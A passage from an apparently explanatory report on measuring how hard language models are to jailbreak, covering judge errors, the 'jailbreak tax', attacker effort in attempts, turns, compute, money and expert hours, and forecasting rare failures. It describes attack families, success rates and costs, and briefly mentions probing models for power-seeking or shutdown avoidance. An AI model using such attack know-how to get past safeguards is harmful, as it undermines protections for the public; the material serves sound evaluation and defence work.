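| StrongREJECT | 25.7% | about 97% |
| JailbreakRadar | 98.6% | 9.3% |
| Keyword filter with Llama Guard | 0% | 100% |

JailbreakRadar caught almost every successful attack but also flagged nine out of ten failed ones. StrongREJECT missed about three quarters of the successful attacks. JailMeter, which Huang and colleagues designed, extracts the parts of the response that bear on the original request and judges only those. It scored best, but that result calls for some caution because the same team chose the definition of success and labelled the responses.

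Mu, an independent researcher, tested six judges on these 330 responses and on another 400 that included refusals. The five judges that need a general language model all used the same one. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 responses and 95.2% of the 330, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful. The JADES team also created the set of 400, but JADES also did best on the other team's 330 responses, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation.

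StrongREJECT came second in Mu's test, with 93.0% accuracy on the same 330 responses where Huang and colleagues had found that it missed most successful jailbreaks. JailMeter ranked below it. The main difference is that Huang and colleagues ran both methods on GPT-4o-mini, whereas Mu used a version of Qwen modified to refuse less. A judge's published accuracy therefore applies only to the combination of instructions and model that was tested, and an evaluator who changes either has to measure it again.

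MLCommons checked its own judge, a group of models working in stages, against 859 responses that people had labelled. The judge missed 16.4% of the violations and flagged 37.9% of the safe responses. MLCommons had tuned it to miss few violations, which tends to produce more false alarms, and says both error rates are above its target. The human labels have weaknesses too, since one person labelled all but the first 40 responses. Nine reviewers labelled those 40 and agreed closely on which were violations, with a reliability score of 0.88.

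Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark's main results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and an even larger share of unsafe ones must flag at least 37.9% of all responses, but this judge flagged only 18.65% of the responses under attack. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than the typical response in the benchmark. The true rate of unsafe responses is therefore unknown, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They consider the judge stable enough to rank models, which is reasonable if it makes similar errors on all of them, but a model that writes in an unusual format could get an unfair score.

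### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates on the kind of response being tested, simple algebra can remove their average effect. The judge flags real failures that it catches and safe responses that it mistakes for failures, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

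If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of responses, the corrected failure rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. In a test of 1,000 responses, about 23 are real failures, and the judge catches 21 of them. It also flags 3% of the other 977, which is 29, so more than half of the 50 flagged responses are false alarms.

Now suppose the judge flags only 3%. The numerator is then 0.03 + 0.97 − 1 = 0, so the corrected rate is also zero. False alarms alone would produce the same 3% for a model that never fails, so the test can't distinguish this model's failure rate from zero. The true rate could still be above zero, because the 3% could include some real failures if the judge happened to raise fewer false alarms than expected. An observed rate below 3% gives a negative corrected rate, which means that chance or a wrong estimate of specificity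 has affected the result.

The judge's specificity is also an estimate. If the evaluator measured 97% on 257 safe responses, as many as Huang and colleagues had, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 95% to 99%. With an observed failure rate of 5%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to 4.5%. Sending more prompts to the model wouldn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity.

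Having people read every flagged response is often the best remedy. In the example, they would read 50 responses instead of 1,000 and confirm about 21 failures. If the readers are right, this removes the false alarms. Dividing 21 by the judge's sensitivity of 90% then accounts for the failures it missed, giving an estimated total of 23. In high-stakes use, where the tolerable failure rate may be far below 1%, an automatic judge without such a check is of little use for measuring the rate.

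False alarms also accumulate when an attacker gets several tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with 50 tries per request, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as broken if its errors were independent. Counting a request as broken when any of many tries succeeds therefore requires a judge with a far lower false-alarm rate than scoring a single response does.

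### Do jailbroken models give worse answers?

Correctly judging that a model complied does not show how good its help was. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues used the term "jailbreak tax" for the drop in a model's performance under a jailbreak. According to the summary in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 study tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku with mathematics and biology questions, and the loss ranged from almost nothing to over 90%. If most jailbreaks caused large losses, a high attack success rate would overstate the danger.

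Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found a much smaller loss in stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and asked harmless multiple-choice questions with known answers, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. An attack optimised by automated search to evade Anthropic's classifiers lowered Opus's score by only about 2%.

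Much of the difference within this study comes from whether the model could read the question. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the text, and the weaker models often couldn't decode it, so they couldn't answer regardless of what they knew about biology. Opus 4.5 decoded several of the codes that Haiku couldn't.

The choice of attacks explains part of the difference between the two studies. The largest losses in 2025 came from attacks in which another language model rephrases the request. Huang and colleagues observed that such rephrasing can drift from the original question, so that the model answers a different one. Zhu and colleagues left such attacks out and put every question into a fixed template. They also tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best, as a persistent attacker would. The two results are compatible, since the 2025 study also found attacks with almost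 no loss. The loss depends on the attack and the model, and a capable model loses little when the attack leaves the question intact.

The newer result covers only one company's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past that company's current classifiers. The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning, by an average of 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. A short multiple-choice test may therefore understate how much a jailbreak would hinder a long project.

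Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax, the loss of ability that a jailbreak can cause, when arguing that a model is safe. This is sound advice for high-stakes use, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that preserves the model's abilities. An evaluator who still wants to rely on the tax can repeat their method by applying the successful jailbreak to harmless questions of similar difficulty and comparing the model's scores with and without it.

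## Measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the attack took. Suppose somebody asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models a rate of 100%. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that evaluators should borrow the work factor from computer security, where it means the computation an attacker needs to break a system. People who attack language models can use repeated attempts, conversation, computation, money or expert time, and a model that resists one kind of effort may give way easily to another.

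### Repeated attempts

If every request is equally easy to break, an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The average success rate is also 1% if a tenth of the requests break on 10% of attempts and the rest never break, but then even unlimited attempts would break only a tenth of the requests.

| Attempts per request | Requests broken if all are equally weak | Requests broken if only a tenth are weak |
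|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% |

If an evaluator can send 1,000 prompts and about 1% of attempts succeed overall, sending 100 requests ten times each would break on average about ten requests if all were equally weak, and six or seven if only a tenth were weak. Chance could easily produce that difference. Sending ten requests 100 times each would break about six if all were equally weak and about one if only a tenth were weak, which is a much clearer difference. But ten requests cover few kinds of harm, so it makes sense to measure the success rate on a large set and the effect of persistence on a small random sample of that set.

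Simply repeating a harmful request seems to work less well against current models than it did against Llama 2, where it succeeded for 83% of one set of requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, by sending each model every harmful request ten times without a jailbreak. The models complied with almost none of the requests about chemistry and explosives. The study's requests were also more plainly harmful than some of those in the Llama 2 test, so better training explains only part of the difference.

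Each attempt also gives the operator a chance to notice the attacker. Suppose every failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. An attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts then has about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account, and needs six accounts on average. A test run from an account that nobody will close leaves out this risk. The risk matters little to an attacker who can open accounts freely, but it could be enough to stop an employee who has only one login to a military network.

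### Longer conversations

An attacker can also respond to what the model writes instead of repeating the same request. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single prompts with such conversations on 15 closed models, whose parameters aren't public. The success rate per attack ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The table shows seven of the models.

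| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

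The single-prompt rate alone could be a poor basis for choosing a model. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost equal rates on single prompts, but in conversations, jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-5.4 more than twice as often as against Claude Opus 4.5. The two Grok rows come from the same model with one setting changed, so an evaluator has to test the settings that the operator will use.

The lower rates for Amazon's Nova models in conversation suggest that the two tests used attacks of different strength. Extra turns can't make an attacker's job harder, because the attacker could always stop after the first. Cisco's team had deliberately included prompts with high success rates in its collection. Each column is useful for comparing models, but the change between columns doesn't measure the effect of extra turns alone. To measure that, an evaluator would give the same attacker the same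 requests and record how many had succeeded after one, five and ten turns.

Conley and Chang also divided the conversations by strategy and found that the attacker's success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Across all 15 models, the average success rate ranged only from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role play. Within each strategy, the success rates against the weakest and strongest models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

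Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. Its researchers tested bare models, without the filters and instructions that operators normally add. They ran about 466 conversational attacks per model, so the lower rates have a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way. With that margin, the test can't rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-5.4 Mini, at 12.18%, but the results for Gemini 3 Pro differ by far more than sampling error could explain.

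### Unfamiliar wording

A single prompt can be enough to jailbreak a model if its wording is unlike anything in the model's safety training. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests from an MLCommons benchmark in five scholarly and literary styles. They tested each prompt once on each of 31 models. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, compared with 55.75% for the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark overall. Average success rates for the five styles ranged from about 37% to 65%.

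These attacks took very little effort. Once the researchers had written the rewriting instructions, a program could produce thousands of prompts without using any of the models' responses. Success rates varied widely by developer. The rewritten requests succeeded 16.73% of the time on Anthropic's models, about 42% on OpenAI's, and more than 65% on several other developers' models.

Maple and colleagues' rewording of MLCommons requests had a much smaller effect, an increase of less than eight points. Their attacks came mostly from published work, so developers had had a chance to train against them, whereas Galisai and colleagues used less familiar styles. The difference fits the idea of mismatched generalization, but the two teams also used different models, requests and judges, so unfamiliar wording may not explain all of it. Galisai and colleagues' judges could also mark a response as unsafe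 for engaging positively with the request, even if it wouldn't have helped a criminal.

### Attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it against existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and design an attack to defeat it. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and others, 2025) tested 12 recently published defences this way. The papers proposing those defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

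The low success rates in the original papers may have been accurate for the attacks those researchers used, but they didn't measure how much effort an attacker who knew about the defence would need. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and had time to change their methods. Unless both are true, a low success rate mostly shows resistance to old attacks.

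*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much adaptation matters on more recent commercial models. Franco attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful only if at least four of five judge models labeled it harmful. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, counting a whole search on one request as a single attack.

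| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, without feedback | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search that revises prompts after reading the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises had almost stopped working, even with nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. The search, in which a language model acted as the attacker without a human expert, succeeded far more often. Just over half of its successes on the two Fable models came at the first step. Franco concludes that more steps bring diminishing returns, but he allowed only three, so his results don't rule out a slow campaign that succeeds after hundreds.

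The rewording and the search combined had a success rate of 5.76% on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. A newer version can therefore be easier to break than the one it replaces. The size of the increase is uncertain because Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1 that may have been more persuasive. He doubts that this explains the whole gap.

Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the attacks in these two families, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the searches that drew a response, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. Franco infers that much of Fable 5's advantage under search came from declining to engage. An attacker still gets nothing from an empty response, so the original rates are the better guide to the effort needed today. The adjusted rates would matter more if Anthropic made Fable 5 answer more often.

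### Computation

Attempts are a poor unit for comparing different kinds of attack, because one attempt may take a single prompt and another may take thousands of calculations to prepare. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform to run a model. For a model with N parameters processing L tokens, or small pieces of text, the number is about

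2 × N × L.

Processing 300 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4.8 trillion operations. The researchers add up the operations over a series of attempts and average the totals over all requests. Their main measure is the average computation an attacker has used when half of the requests have succeeded.

They applied it to ten small open-weight models, allowing at most ten steps per request. The attacks were ready-made templates, prompts that a second language model rewrote after each refusal, and a white-box search that uses the target's parameters. The table shows how many trillions of operations were needed to break half of HarmBench's 200 requests.

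| Model | Templates | Rewriting | White-box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3 after instruction tuning | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| Tulu 3 after all its training | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3 with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

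Between the small and the large Qwen2.5 model, the compute needed for the white-box search rose twentyfold, but the compute needed for the templates rose less than threefold. A sensible attacker would use the templates, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. Model size alone may also explain much of the twentyfold increase. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so it needs 14 times as many operations to process the same text, even if it is no better at refusing.

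Later training didn't always make models harder to break. Tulu 3 resisted all three attacks best after instruction tuning, and the preference training and reinforcement learning that followed made it easier to break. Extra safety training on Qwen3 made the template and rewriting attacks take more effort, but the white-box search succeeded on 67% of requests within ten steps, up from 36%. A developer who had tested only the two lower-effort attacks would have missed that increase.

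None of these attacks took much computation. The white-box runs took between three and ten hours on one GPU for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. That would not deter anybody, but measuring the computation helps evaluators compare attacks and find weak spots. Within a single model, for example, some kinds of harm took up to five times as much computation to elicit as others.

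Computation is also a less informative measure of effort for a closed model, because the attacker can't see its parameters and the owner's computers run it. An attacker can still develop an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one. When the researchers transferred white-box attacks to another model, 15% of the requests succeeded. This success rate is low, but the method doesn't require access to the target's parameters.

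### Money

For a closed model, the attacker's cost depends on the price per prompt and the number of prompts needed to find a working jailbreak. Timm and colleagues estimated this cost for four leading models. They define a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Their five domains are chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each.

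They began with 67 jailbreak techniques, which can form over 100 million combinations. Testing them all would have cost too much, so they drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer choose another 500. Each combination first had to succeed on half of eight sampled requests in a domain, then on half of another 24. Only combinations that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests.

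| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 is a lower limit that depends on the size of the test. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would. The researchers convert that share into the least an attacker should expect to spend. Testing twice as many combinations and still finding nothing would have roughly doubled the limit without making the models any safer. They give the same limit for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where their random search also found nothing.

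The cost of jailbreaking the weaker models depends on how it is calculated. The $58 is an average over many jailbreaks, some of them nearly identical. When Timm and colleagues instead estimated the cost of finding just one, allowing for such near-copies, they got $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. An attacker who skipped the cheap first round of testing would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

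The models ranked in the same order under every method, but the order of the domains changed. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyberattacks as Grok's weakest domain, at $24. In the estimate that allows for copies, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four domains where Grok failed. The evidence therefore supports calling Grok 4.5 much easier to break than Fable 5, but it doesn't establish which domain xAI should repair first.

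Errors by the judge models make the biology results less reassuring. The judges missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked. If they missed a third of the successful answers for every technique, a technique that always worked would score 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. The miss rate can't be that high for every technique, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Even so, finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cyberattacks, where the judges missed 11%.

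#### What the price leaves out

The estimates count only the fees for using the model, not the cost of building the toolkit, the expert's wages or the accounts an attacker might lose. They therefore understate what a jailbreak would cost somebody starting from nothing.

Other omissions make a jailbreak look more expensive. Timm and colleagues excluded every attack that adapts to the target's responses, because adaptive searches cost too much to run across so many combinations and requests. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The $14,200 figure therefore applies to somebody who tries combinations at random with the study's toolkit, and somebody with a better method might pay far less.

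This exclusion can hide harmful responses. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, but Franco recorded 620 harmful responses from Fable 5 and 1,315 from Opus 4.8. Both results can be right because Franco's search could fit a new prompt to each request and needed to succeed only once, while a universal jailbreak has to work repeatedly. Franco's requests also covered a much wider range of harms, including insults and misinformation. A fraudster who wants one convincing letter needs only the kind of success Franco counted, but someone planning a complex attack may need hundreds of answers and would gain much more from a universal jailbreak.

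Evaluators should also compare the price of a jailbreak with what the attacker stands to gain. For the fraudster who could take £240,000 from the travel company's refund agent, spending £10,000 to find a successful wording would be very profitable. With payments capped at £5,000, the same search would lose money, although the model would be no harder to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues similarly argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. This works best against attackers who want money. A government preparing for war might pay millions to distort an opponent's intelligence summary for one night.

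#### The Minimal Standard

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that governments and companies have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. FAR.AI has proposed the Minimal Standard for Safeguards as a starting point. Under this standard, developers would use the best established protections, so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with weapons or cyberattacks.

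The standard is based on what other developers have already achieved. If Anthropic and OpenAI can stop these attacks in everyday products, another developer can't plausibly claim that doing so is impossible. FAR.AI argues that each developer's safeguards matter for everyone, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 do little to prevent an attack if Grok 4.5 is capable enough to help with it.

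Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a failure shows that a model can be broken cheaply by methods its competitors already resist. Passing shows only that the model resisted a sample of fixed attacks in five domains, and FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Like MLCommons' hazards, the domains leave out fraudulent payments and false intelligence reports. An operator concerned about those would need new requests and a price limit based on what a successful attacker would gain.

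### Expert time

In FAR.AI's test, 77% of the combinations chosen by the expert were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert chose the combinations from general experience, without tailoring them to either model. This experience made no visible difference on models that resisted everything, but the expert was also not allowed to adapt to their responses.

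The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lets its experts adapt their attacks. It often reports its results as the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, by which it means a technique that a person can keep using throughout a harmful project that takes many exchanges with the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies said that this time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours over six months for some models, but the testers still broke every system they tried.

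That is a 42-fold increase, and the experts were probably improving too, since Davies described attackers and defenders as developing together. A team using its old methods might have needed even longer. Davies attributed the models' improved resistance to developers' work on safeguards. He found that general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance between models, so an operator shouldn't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

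The time needed to develop a jailbreak has not risen steadily beyond seven hours in more recent tests. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

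Timm and colleagues later tried 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's updates may have closed the gap that the institute found, or testing fixed combinations may never have been able to reveal it, however many the researchers tried. If an expert costs $200 an hour, six hours of work costs $1,200, less than a tenth of the $14,200 limit that the same kind of test produced for GPT-5.6 Sol. A price based on random search therefore can't be used to estimate what a skilled attacker would have to spend.

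OpenAI put much more effort into testing GPT-5.6 before its release. In the model's system card, which describes its testing, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

The UK institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of the system card. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and did not appear to reduce the model's ability. OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks and fixed them, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

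These results are a strong argument against relying on automated search alone. A program can try far more prompts than a person, but a person can notice an odd response and follow it up with an idea nobody has programmed. Automated search is well suited to checking that none of thousands of variations on an old jailbreak still works, while people are better at finding new jailbreaks.

#### Problems with counting hours

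A time such as six hours depends on who did the work. The institute's testers have broken many models, and some of what they learned from earlier ones probably carried over. A newcomer might need weeks or might never succeed. The time also depends on the testers' tools, whether they had information that an outsider wouldn't, and whether several people worked at once, since three people working for six hours do 18 hours of work.

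The time to the first success is also a noisy measure. Suppose a team has a constant 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in each hour of work. The team would take ten hours on average, but it has a 41% chance of finishing within five hours and a 12% chance of taking more than 20. A single result of six hours therefore can't distinguish a model that usually takes three hours to jailbreak from one that usually takes 12. Several teams working separately would give a better estimate, and so would letting one team continue until it had found several different jailbreaks.

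If a team works for 20 hours without finding a jailbreak, the evaluator should report that none was found in that time and describe the team. The evaluator should not call the model unbreakable, because a longer test might still find a jailbreak.

The effort a jailbreak takes per request also depends on how many times it can be used before the developer fixes the weakness. If an attacker spends six hours finding a universal jailbreak and then uses it for 1,000 requests, the search averages about 22 seconds per request. If the developer notices and fixes the weakness after ten requests, the average is 36 minutes. Faster detection can therefore multiply the attacker's effort per request without making the first jailbreak any harder to find. An evaluator can estimate this effect by recording how long a known jailbreak took to find and how long it keeps working after its first use.

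### Attackers without expertise

Most people who might misuse a model have never worked as red-teamers, so the time an expert takes can overstate how easily they would succeed. But automated tools now provide some of the missing skill. Franco's attacks ran without a human expert, and Galisai and colleagues needed only one automatic rewrite. FAR.AI says a person could find the components of some of its successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with an ordinary web search.

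A novice who finds jailbreak techniques may not use them well. FAR.AI's random search required no judgement about which techniques to combine, but it did require a toolkit built by specialists, a set of test requests and a way to recognise success. A novice might give up on a method that would have worked on the third attempt, or accept a wrong answer because it sounds confident. In a military or financial setting, the novice would also need to know which document or payment to target.

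Tests with people are the best way to measure how much these obstacles matter. An evaluator could give ordinary computer users a harmless substitute task, such as getting a library's assistant to reveal the ending of a novel, and compare their results with those of experts given the same time limit. Every participant should have the tools that a real attacker could easily obtain, including another language model. The evaluator should record how long participants take and how many of them succeed, because an average success rate could come from a few gifted participants who succeed on every attempt. If even one in 10,000 users of a public service had that ability, a service with a million users would have 100 capable attackers.

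### GPT-6 Astra and other later models

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 12 attempts for each success instead of two or three.

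That would still only slightly delay an attacker whose program can make 12 attempts a minute. The benefit would be much greater if most of the remaining failures came from a few requests, or if monitoring led to accounts being closed after a handful of attempts. In the Astra system card, OpenAI also says that the model resists jailbreaks better over longer interactions, and that it checked Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier tests. The company's own assessments suggest that Astra is harder to break than its predecessor, but a refusal rate can't be converted into the hours an expert would need.

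Commercial rankings cover some other recent models, but they should be read with caution. F5, which sells security products, gives Grok 4.7 a security score of 93.31 in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, slightly above GPT-5.4's 93.21. Grok may have improved since FAR.AI tested version 4.5, or F5 may be measuring a different kind of resistance. Running FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations on Grok 4.7 would help settle the question, because FAR.AI already has Grok 4.5's results on the same attacks.

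## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

An expert who jailbreaks a model has shown that a failure exists, but a test that finds no failures proves much less than it seems to. Suppose the waterworks' model answers 1,000 dosing questions correctly. Its failure rate could be zero, 1 in a million, or even 1 in 500. A model that fails once in 500 questions on average still has about a 14% chance of answering all 1,000 correctly.

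### What a clean test proves

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, an evaluator sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the solution is very close to ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a model with a higher rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time.

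| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 trials a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 347 days |

The waterworks need a failure rate near 1 in a billion, so their test would take most of a year, and they would have to start again whenever the developer updated the model. A single failure during a test raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

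If the judge catches only 90% of failures, the test needs about 33,000 trials instead of 30,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, people have to read more than 300 of those answers before they can conclude that the test found no failures.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats them as independent draws from an operating profile, meaning a particular user's mix of requests and conditions. One model can therefore have a different failure rate for each user. Questions that an engineer writes in July may never mention frozen pipes, so passing them all would be weak evidence of how the model will perform in January. Rewording 100 questions 300 times each produces 30,000 trials, but if the rewordings of each question all pass or fail together, they count as only 100 trials and the upper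 limit on the failure rate is 3%.

### Harmful answers behind a refusal

A failure can be rare because the input is unusual, or because the model only occasionally gives a bad answer to an ordinary input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often the second kind occurs. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models and collected 10,000 answers to each request.

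When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes, because even a tiny false-alarm rate adds up over 10,000 answers. Olmo's low figure means the judge raised few false alarms on its answers, but it may have raised more on Llama's. Even so, the result suggests that two requests can look equally safe in a short test when one is far more likely to lead to a failure eventually.

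### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those hidden differences to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test. They call the chance that one answer to a query shows the harmful behaviour the query's elicitation probability. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
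2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score that one query in n should exceed is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and the matching probability is p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

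The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The highest values in large samples tend towards one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow one of these, the Gumbel pattern, in which log S is nearly a straight line at the top end.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have one of at least 1 in 10,000. The values in the table come from extending a line through those two points.

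| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

An evaluator who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But the forecast is that a million queries would include one that causes a failure about once in every 15 attempts.

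Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using two Claude models and versions of them without safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, and 72% of them came within a factor of ten. Underestimates could lead a developer to release an unsafe model, and the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

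Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, because researchers can calculate that without sampling any answers. A real attacker would accept many different sentences. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. In that test, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

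The method also worked without an attacker. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. However, multiple-choice answers are only weak evidence of what a model would do when it can act.

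#### When the line bends

According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the forecast works only if the line stays straight all the way to the size of the deployment and the test includes the kinds of task that will score highest in deployment.

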